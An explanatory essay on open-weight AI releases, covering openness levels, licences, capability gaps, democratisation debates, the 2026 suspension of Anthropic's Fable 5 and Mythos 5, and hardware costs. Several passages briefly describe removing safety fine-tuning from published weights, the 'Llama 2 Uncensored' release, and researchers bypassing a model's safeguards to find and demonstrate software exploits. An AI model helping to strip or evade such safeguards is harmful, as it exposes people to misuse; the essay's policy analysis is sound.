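# Open-weight release of AI models: public access, transparency and trust between states

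## What is released when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through the company that made it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their best language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to those models over the internet, though OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models.

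Supporters of publishing model weights argue that it lets citizens use AI on their own terms, while a closed service lets them buy only what a company chooses to sell. Critics answer that a published model can help criminals or hostile states, and that nobody can take it back. Some also argue that a government has less reason to fear a rival's models if it can examine them. All of these arguments depend on what the developer releases, which is usually less than the word "open" suggests.

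### A model with two weights

Suppose a very small model does nothing except decide whether to answer a question. It takes in two facts. One is whether the question asks how to do something (h is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't), and the other is whether it mentions a poison (p is 1 or 0). The model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results:

score = 3h + 0p

It then uses the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) to turn the score into a probability of answering. For "How do I bake bread?" the score is 3, so the probability is about 95%. "How do I make a poison?" has the same probability because the poison weight is 0. Calculating an output from an input in this way, without changing the weights, is called inference.

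The developer set the weights in training by running the model on many examples, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller, more targeted set of examples. If the developer fine-tunes the model on poison questions paired with refusals, the poison weight falls, say to −6. The score for the poison question then drops to 3 − 6 = −3 and the probability of an answer falls to about 5%, while the probability for the bread question stays at 95%.

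That −6 is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop the model from helping with harm. But it is a number in a file, and anyone who has the file can train it back towards 0. Other safeguards are separate from the weights, such as a filter that screens questions before they reach the model, or monitoring that flags a customer who keeps asking about poisons. These run on the developer's servers, so the published file doesn't include them.

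Real models work on the same principle with far more numbers, and nobody can point to a single weight that produces a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from late 2026, has 2.8 trillion, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A release must also include the formula, which in practice means a description of the model's structure and the code for running it. It need not include the training examples or the training code. Someone who downloads the model gets the result of training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, but may learn very little about how the developer did it.

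### From closed to open source

Developers can release a model at several levels of openness. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, described a gradient from fully closed models, through hosted services and programming interfaces, to downloadable and fully open ones. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides the range similarly. The table below uses the report's levels and most of its examples, and adds what the developer holds back at each level.

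| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer holds back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Weights, data, code, and control over every use | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | The same | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | Weights, data, code, and the power to refuse a fine-tuning job | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
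| Open weights | Download, run, fine-tune and copy the model | Training data and training code | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code with restrictions | Study and repeat the training as well | Permission for some uses | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | Nothing needed to rebuild the model | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

The largest step in the table is the one to open weights. Before that step, every use of the model runs on machines that the developer controls or has chosen, so the developer can monitor it, charge for it and cut it off. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without the developer even knowing.

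Many companies call a model "open source" once its weights are published. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to this. Its definition requires a program's source code because that is the form in which a programmer would prefer to change the program. Weights are easier to change than a compiled program, since anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them, but they fit this idea badly because, like a compiled program, they reveal little about how they were made.

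In 2024 the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* lists the four freedoms it names: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To grant these freedoms, a developer must publish the weights, along with the code used to train the system and process its data.

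The hard part was the training data. InfoQ (2024) describes the requirement as detailed information about where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and processed it. The Open Source Initiative's description also includes all the training data that the developer may legally share. The two descriptions are compatible. A hospital releasing a model, for example, can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them closely enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set. Critics of a weaker data rule have a point, though, because a description doesn't let anyone search the original records for errors.

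Few well-known models meet the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network of open-source offices, list Llama and Mixtral among the systems that do not comply, and OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI. They also list BLOOM as an example, although its licence forbids certain uses and the definition's first freedom allows any use, so even people who work with the definition haven't applied it quite consistently.

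James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI criticizes weights-only releases in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He says users can download such a model and keep their data away from the company, but can't see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution," not an open model. The institute asks for releases that meet the top class of the Linux Foundation's grading scheme, the Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release code, tools and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

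Licences vary even among models at the same level. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that people may use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Such terms matter to large companies, but they don't physically stop anyone who has the file from using it in ways the licence forbids.

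### Why publication goes one way

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't reverse the decision once it has published, because the copies are on other people's machines. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a real barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, while the developer of an open one can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

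In 2026, according to Stanford HAI, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. No order to a developer could have done that to models whose weights were already public.

A developer can change its release policy with each new model. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API.

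A developer who is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, because waiting leaves them free to either publish or withhold the weights later. It is less clear how strong that reason is, since an older model is worth less to potential users and someone else may publish an equally capable one in the meantime.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. It then published larger and larger versions, including one with 774 million weights in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November, after it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August other researchers had already built a replica for about $50,000 in computing costs. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download,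 and that July Meta itself published the successor, Llama 2.

The next turning point came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July 2026, again offering the model as a service before releasing the weights. On 17 July the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) described where K3 would stand "if weights are released", and the weights then appeared on Hugging Face. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open-weight language model released up to then.

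### How far open models trail at the end of 2026

Chinese companies release the strongest open models, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is arguably the strongest of them. Moonshot made it available through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. IT之家 reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on people's real work sessions with AI agents.

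The most careful general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, and the difference is too small to show that the gap is growing. Bengio and colleagues, who also draw on Epoch's index, give a looser figure of less than a year. Epoch had published no newer general estimate by late November 2026, so the four-month figure predates both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

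*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models as the time from the earliest date on which any closed model reached a given score to the release of an open model with that score. In June 2026 this gave a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. The lag shows how old the equivalent closed model is, but it doesn't predict how long open developers will need to reach 60. It is also measured on the day an open model comes out, when the gap is at its smallest.

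The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, has 151.6 points, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5. Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap. An average over several models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but "about four months" is still not precise to the week.

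Four months may also understate the open models' lag. Tests with unpublished questions, which developers can't have trained for, have shown a lag almost twice as long as public benchmarks do, though some of the difference may be due to outside hosts running the open models badly. The lag can also be longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and a similar lag for cyber capabilities.

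Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro are just as uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests independent work in a computer's command line, the company reports 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a science version of the same test, it reports 38.1% against Astra's 68.1%. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* cautioned at the launch that nobody had independently checked these figures, and a developer has little reason to choose tests that understate its model's abilities. Moonshot did not run Agent Arena, so the model's 13th place there is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

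Still, open models that trail closed ones by some months are more useful now than they were in early 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. It is more persuasive in arguing that, by comparison, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies had been paying Anthropic for.

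## The argument that open weights make citizens users, not consumers

An open model that does useful work gives people an alternative to buying the same work from a company. Whether it also changes their position as citizens depends on what they can do with it that a customer can't. A consumer, in this argument, can only buy or receive a model's outputs, while a user can run, inspect, change and pass on the model itself. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

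1. People who reach a model only through a company's service are consumers, because the company decides what they may do with the model and for how long.
2. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, change it, pass it on and keep it without the company's permission.
3. Ordinary citizens can exercise these powers, or benefit when others do.
4. These powers give citizens the kind of control over AI that matters to them as citizens.
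5. Therefore, publishing weights makes citizens users of AI and not only its consumers.

A copy of the weights does give its holder these powers, and there are documented cases of people using them. It is harder to show that ordinary citizens can do the same, which depends largely on cost and skill. The claim about control is the most disputed, since a person can fully control the model on their laptop and still have no influence over the AI that their bank or government uses.

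### From free software to a "right to AI"

The idea that people gain control over software when they can change it goes back to Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the free software movement in the 1980s. He defined free software by four freedoms, which the Open Source AI Definition adapted as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Stallman worried that a program's developer gains power over people who can't change it. He called those people users too, so the contrast between users and consumers isn't his.

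*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, links the freedoms to democracy, arguing that open-source AI spreads power over the technology among more people. Its main proposal, though, is for the public to share in regulating AI, whether the models are open or closed.

In 2004 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly coined the phrase "architecture of participation" for software that outsiders can extend without asking anyone, a quality he thought debates about licences missed. Unix had grown through collaboration even though AT&T owned it. OpenOffice was open source, but it came as one large block of code and never attracted much of a community. The Apache web server, which he gives as a success, had a small core to which anyone could add features, and it overtook the all-in-one products of Netscape and Microsoft. In 2026 O'Reilly applied the idea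 to AI, contrasting a model that people can adjust and build with to "an appliance you rent." He considers open weights "just table stakes," the minimum for taking part.

*The Freedom to Create?* (François and Surman, 2025) is the closest source for the claim about consumers. Camille François studies digital disinformation at Columbia University, and Mark Surman heads the Mozilla Foundation. They begin by quoting the 2004 Free Culture Manifesto's call for a culture of "participation, not merely consumption," and use the four freedoms to work out what participation in AI would require. But they want people to take part in making technology, "not just using it." So to them, someone who merely uses AI is still fairly passive, and the "user" in the argument above has to be someone who can do what they call making.

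*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts consumers with citizens. It adapts to AI a ladder of participation that the American planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, reducing its eight rungs to four tiers. Arnstein's ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation that officials can ignore, to citizen control at the top. In the lowest of the paper's tiers, people are consumers who use a service and perhaps fill in a survey. In the second, companies take some public input but still make the decisions. In the third, governments set the rules. In the highest, citizens have considerable authority through bodies such as local assemblies and trusts that manage training data.

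Downloading a model isn't on this ladder, because the tiers describe who takes part in decisions about AI and a download involves no such decision. Mushkani and colleagues do recommend that local developers fine-tune models on data from their own communities, which open weights make easier. But they mainly want people to have a say in what AI systems are for, what data they use and what risks are acceptable. François and Surman are more concerned with what people can create, so a person could get everything the two ask for and still be in the lowest tier.

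### What people do with a copy

Customers of closed models are less passive than the word "consumer" suggests. Some companies let them fine-tune a model on the company's servers. They can also write the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools and the files that serve as its memory. Addy Osmani, who chairs an AI conference with O'Reilly, told him that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights," but that they constantly rewrite this surrounding software. That is one person's impression, but he works with software developers, who are more likely than most people to have the skills to change weights.

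These customers lack security. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain the problem using domination, a term from political philosophy for being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that he will treat them well tomorrow. The paper is about companies that invite the public to help design AI and can end that involvement at any moment, but its reasoning also applies to a supplier that can change or withdraw a service, however generous its terms are today.

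Running a model on one's own machine removes that dependence and keeps the work private, since questions needn't leave the machine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted in November about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. The model has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. By contrast, Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its closed model Fable 5 for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defends this rule as a way to study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The absence of such monitoring on a private laptop protects honest users and criminals equally.

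People can also adapt a model that someone else trained. François and Surman give the example of Jake Elwes, an artist who used 1,000 pictures of drag queens to retrain a model built for recognising faces, in a work about gender and surveillance. They also cite Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona in New Zealand, who have digitised oral histories in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and are building a language model. This is a good example of people fitting AI to their own community, but a less straightforward one for open weights, because they are building the model themselves and control who may use the recordings so that others can't exploit them.

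Their caution is reasonable. In a project on machine translation for African languages, volunteers produced data and benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and Mushkani and colleagues report that outsiders repackaged some of this work as products. If a community publishes its recordings, or a model trained on them, it can't choose who benefits. A small language community may benefit from a large company's open weights and still have good reasons not to publish its own.

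When developers share modified models, other people can benefit from changes they couldn't make themselves. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which refused to provide a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo" on the grounds that extremely spicy condiments aren't safe. Other developers removed the safeguards and published the result as Llama 2 Uncensored, which supplies the recipe. Anyone who found Meta's version too cautious could then download the modified one without knowing how to fine-tune a model. Developers also use this route to distribute models that no longer refuse much more harmful requests.

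### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The power to keep a model matters most when its provider has to withdraw it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

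Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test.

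The legal basis was uncertain. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the rules covered models that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

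Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers could use Fable again from the next day. But Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models.

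When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Customers could not keep the earlier version, whereas the owner of a downloaded model could have.

The episode lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. Still, it supports the premise that a consumer's access depends on other people's decisions, since neither the customers nor the company had chosen to end the service.

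Days after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Anyone who downloaded it had a model that Washington couldn't switch off, though a weaker one than Fable. Many people instead use open models through a hosting company, which can cut them off. If it does, they can take the same weights to another host, an option Fable's customers didn't have.

Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) that "sovereignty is not achieved merely by downloading model weights." A country also needs to control its data, computing power, security and updates. In his view, a government that replaces an American service with a Chinese model on its own servers escapes American orders but still depends on the Chinese developer's training choices. He is right that this dependence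 remains, but the developer can't use it to turn off the copy that the government already has. How much the training choices matter depends on whether the government can find and correct the ones it dislikes.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

Companies often describe wider access to AI as "democratising" it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use the word for four goals, which sometimes conflict. Published weights help with some of these goals much more than with others.

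| What is to become more democratic | The goal | What published weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Free copies for people with suitable hardware |
| Development | More people can help to design and build AI | A finished model to adapt, usually without the data and code needed to rebuild it |
| Profits | More people share in the money AI makes | A chance for other firms to earn money from the model, with no duty to share it |
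| Governance | The public influences decisions about AI | Nothing directly, since the developer alone usually decides whether to publish |

A hosted service can democratise the use of AI at least as well as a download. One of Microsoft's plans for democratising AI was to build it into every application people use, and a person with little schooling can use ChatGPT to write a formal complaint. Seger and colleagues count both as examples of democratising use, although the people involved may only be consumers. So even if open weights help more people use AI, that doesn't show that they make citizens users rather than consumers.

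Open weights do the most to widen participation in AI development. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese." With the weights, Vietnamese developers could adapt the model without first convincing a foreign company that it was worth doing. Seger and colleagues point out that training people, providing computing power and organising projects can also widen participation. More than 1,000 volunteers from around the world spent a year helping to make the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, and so were more involved than if they had only downloaded it. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it.

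Releasing weights indirectly affects how profits are shared. A free model may lower prices and help small firms compete, but the methods Seger and colleagues discuss transfer money, such as taxes, donations and a proposed "Windfall Clause." Under that clause, an AI company would bind itself to give away a large part of its profits if they reached, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. Publishing weights imposes no such duty, and a licence can protect the developer's share, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

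Open weights can conflict with democratic governance of AI. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that mainly helps pharmaceutical researchers but that others could use to find new toxins. The public might prefer to let only a few licensed researchers run the system and to make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Once the developer has published the weights, the public no longer has that choice. Keeping the model closed preserves the choice only if the public has some power over the developer.

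### Control over a finished model

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that answers patients badly in a minority language. The hospital can fine-tune the model on better examples or replace it, but it can't make the developer collect more text in that language for the next version, and it may never learn why this version was trained on so little of it. A critic can therefore accept that the hospital is a user and still object that it has no say over how the model was made.

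François and Surman largely accept this. They describe most open models as already "baked" and say that taking a model in a truly new direction requires the training software and data as well as the weights. Maas and Moreno Inglés ask for more, because they think real control includes the power to stop a system from being built. They also argue that the few companies that own the necessary computing power will dominate decisions about AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* reports that training a language model like the original ChatGPT takes thousands of processors and up to 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 1,000 American households use in a year, while some finished models run on a basic laptop. People who are given a finished model therefore receive something valuable, but most of them can't make the next one.

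One reply is that changing a model later is a real form of influence, even if the main decisions have already been made. Drew Breunig, a developer whom O'Reilly interviewed, started using the open models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better inside his own software, not because they are cheaper. He worries that leading companies are putting more and more of a product's behaviour into the weights of closed models, where customers can't edit it. On this view, who made the original choices matters less than whether other people can undo them. The reply is most convincing for style and subject matter, and less so for knowledge the model never acquired or a flaw that nobody outside the company has found.

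O'Reilly's own reply relies on competition. He argues that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for another. Developers then have to take some notice of what users want, because those users can leave. This is plausible for businesses that spend a lot on AI, but a small language community has much less leverage, particularly over a developer that gives its model away and loses no revenue when the community stops using it. Mushkani and colleagues similarly argue against relying on consumer choice, because it can neglect people without purchasing power.

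Developers can also ask the public for its views without publishing any weights. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used public input to write principles for a model, and Meta has held "Community Forums" on its technology. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls these promising first steps and proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" by which an organisation could hand over more of its decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that such exercises lack "teeth" as long as the company can ignore the answers. They want the law to require an independent person in the design process who would help choose the participants. The developer would have to show what it did with people's suggestions, and participants could contest the result.

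Releasing weights and giving people a say are largely separate decisions. A company can release a model's weights without consulting anyone, and it can keep them private even after consulting thousands of people. BLOOM's organisers did some consultation and released the weights, but few projects of that kind compete with the leading models.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) doubts that the public needs a direct say in AI. He opposes the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about it, from design to deployment. His argument is about participation in governance, not the release of weights. If he is right, it is not a serious fault of open weights that they give people no say in how models are made. But open weights would then also do less for democracy than the argument's premise about control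 suggests, because democracy didn't require that kind of say.

Himmelreich objects that the call to democratise AI has weak grounds, duplicates existing forms of governance, uses up resources, creates moral oversights of its own and is the wrong response to injustice. Maas and Moreno Inglés set out the reasoning behind the first objection. Public participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could provide one. Himmelreich argues that AI adds nothing new on any of these grounds. When a court uses an AI system, for example, the coercion comes from the court, and democracies already have ways of controlling courts.

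Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it. They count this as a broader form of coercion. They also deny that anyone can separate the effects of AI from those of the society around it, since a developer who decides what counts as a "fair" result builds that decision into every institution that uses the system. To limit the costs, they would involve representative groups rather than the whole population.

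Their argument about developers' choices is stronger than their argument about coercion. A definition of fairness that a company writes into software can affect thousands of decisions even if no legislature has discussed it. But people can't really opt out of electricity or banking either, and most democracies govern those through parliaments and regulators, without involving the public in their design. Maas and Moreno Inglés also concede that a single AI application may involve no new coercion.

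In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that it may have drawbacks and object mainly to dismissing it too early. Ovadya and colleagues partly answer the concern about cost, since they see public participation as most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, which would leave most design choices to specialists.

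Himmelreich would rather improve existing democratic institutions than add new forms of participation, and the order of June 2026 shows why those institutions might need improving. The Commerce Department cut off a service used around the world without consulting other agencies, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would have helped everyone who relied on Fable, whether or not they could run a model of their own.

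They would also help people who never chose to use AI. Suppose a welfare office uses an open model to assess benefit claims. The office is a user in the argument's full sense, while the claimant is neither a user nor a consumer. She can download the same model and perhaps show that it treats people like her unfairly, but she needs a right of appeal to change the office's copy or its decision.

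## What people need before they can use published weights

The claimant who downloads the welfare office's model also needs a computer that can run it. If the model is small, her laptop may be enough. If the office uses something like Kimi K3, she has to buy machines that cost as much as a house or rent time on them. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call published weights "inert" on their own, because only "a small elite" has the money, computing power and engineers to use them. That is a fair description of the largest models, but it overstates the difficulty of using small ones.

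### How much memory a model takes up

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The space they need is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the number of bytes for each one. Developers often store a weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the file four times smaller and usually makes the model a little less accurate. A model with 8 billion weights then needs:

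8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 billion bytes = 4 GB

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

Data centres run large models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models use. A common type has 80 GB of memory, so K3's 1,400 GB would need at least 18 of them for the weights alone. The cloud company Hyperstack puts the actual download at 1.56 TB, which takes 20 accelerators, and explains that K3's 4-bit format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of weights.

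K3 calculates with only 104 billion of its weights at a time. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's own description of the model, lists 896 "experts," or sections of the network, of which K3 selects 16 for each token (a word or part of a word). Using so few at a time saves a great deal of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The machine also needs memory for the conversation, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so a model that only just fits in memory can't handle long documents.

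### A household, a library and a ministry

A household can run a small model on an ordinary gaming computer. An 8-billion-weight model fits on a 16 GB graphics card with plenty of space left. PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards see drastic rises above retail price* (2026) gives a median price of about $805 for one such card in August 2026, up from $570 in June.

Qwen 3.8 27B, which Simon Willison ran on his laptop, is much more capable, and its weights take up 13.5 GB. It fits comfortably in 32 GB of memory if conversations aren't too long, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* reports that in October a small desktop computer with 64 GB cost $2,349 with an AMD processor or $4,999 with an Nvidia one. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than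 running it, so a household that can run Qwen may still be unable to fine-tune it.

A city library might want a model with 70 billion weights, which would also fit on the 64 GB machines but run slowly. To produce each token, a computer must read all of a standard model's weights from memory, in this case 35 GB. Nvidia's small desktop can read 273 GB per second, so its top speed for one person is about 8 tokens per second (273 ÷ 35), and a 300-word answer would take almost a minute. An Apple Mac Studio with 256 GB reads about 1.2 TB per second, which cuts the wait to around 12 seconds. It costs $11,299, according to Engadget's *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive*.

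The library could instead rent an Nvidia H100, an accelerator with 80 GB of memory. In mid-October the average price was about $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). At the lower price, running the model day and night would cost about $24,000 a year, and running it for 50 opening hours a week would cost about $7,000 a year. The library could afford to buy or rent the hardware, but it would also need someone to look after the system.

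A ministry that wants to run K3 on its own premises needs a much larger machine. Eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, with 288 GB of memory each, have 2.3 TB in total, enough for the weights and many simultaneous conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the price of a B300 "rack" at about $600,000 outside China. The article doesn't give the number of accelerators, but the price suggests a server with eight.

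With the older H200, the ministry would need 16 accelerators. Renting one H200 cost $4.56 an hour on 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), so 16 would cost $73 an hour, or about $640,000 a year. That is a modest sum for many national governments but not for most cities.

Electricity costs much less than the hardware. One of Nvidia's workstation cards draws up to 600 watts. Sixteen cards at that power would use about 84,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, which would cost $12,600 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Data-centre accelerators can draw somewhat more, but the bill would still be a small fraction of the rent.

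Hardware prices have been rising quickly. Nvidia's 128 GB desktop went from $4,699 to $6,995 in 2026, and the cost of renting an H200 rose 160% between January and the autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The chairman of SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, expects shortages until at least 2030, while the head of the computer company Acer thinks prices could level off in 2027 (Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*). Households now pay more per gigabyte than they did a year ago, but better small models partly make up for this by reducing the number of gigabytes a useful model needs.

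### From the download to a working service

Someone with the right hardware still has to get the model running, which has become easy for small models. Nvidia provides a program that downloads Qwen 3.8 27B, starts it and connects it to a browser-based coding assistant.

K3, however, has a new internal design. The developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, had to make that design work with the 4-bit format and new ways of managing memory, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes. They had a version ready on release day, but it didn't work for everyone.

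A user on Hugging Face posted an account of installing K3 on 16 H200 accelerators that week. With vLLM, the model took up 130 GB on each 141 GB accelerator. Doubling the number of accelerators to 32 reduced this only to 127 GB when it should have halved it, apparently because vLLM was copying a large part of the model onto every accelerator. The user switched to SGLang, a competing program, which needed 103 GB.

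SGLang also failed at first. The two servers had different names for their network connections, so they couldn't find each other. Then 16 processes crashed while writing to the same shared folder. After the user fixed both problems, K3 started in 13 minutes. The system had room for about 309,000 tokens of conversation, less than a third of what K3 can handle in principle. Later versions have probably removed some of these faults. An engineer with experience of large clusters could solve such faults, but most libraries don't employ one.

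People also need other software before they can do much with the weights. K3's instructions, for example, require the calling program to send back the model's earlier reasoning with each new message, and a developer who leaves this out isn't using the model as Moonshot trained it. Tan and colleagues list search, tools, guaranteed availability and regular updates among the things commercial services add. Free coding assistants now supply some of the tools, but someone still has to repair a library's server when it breaks.

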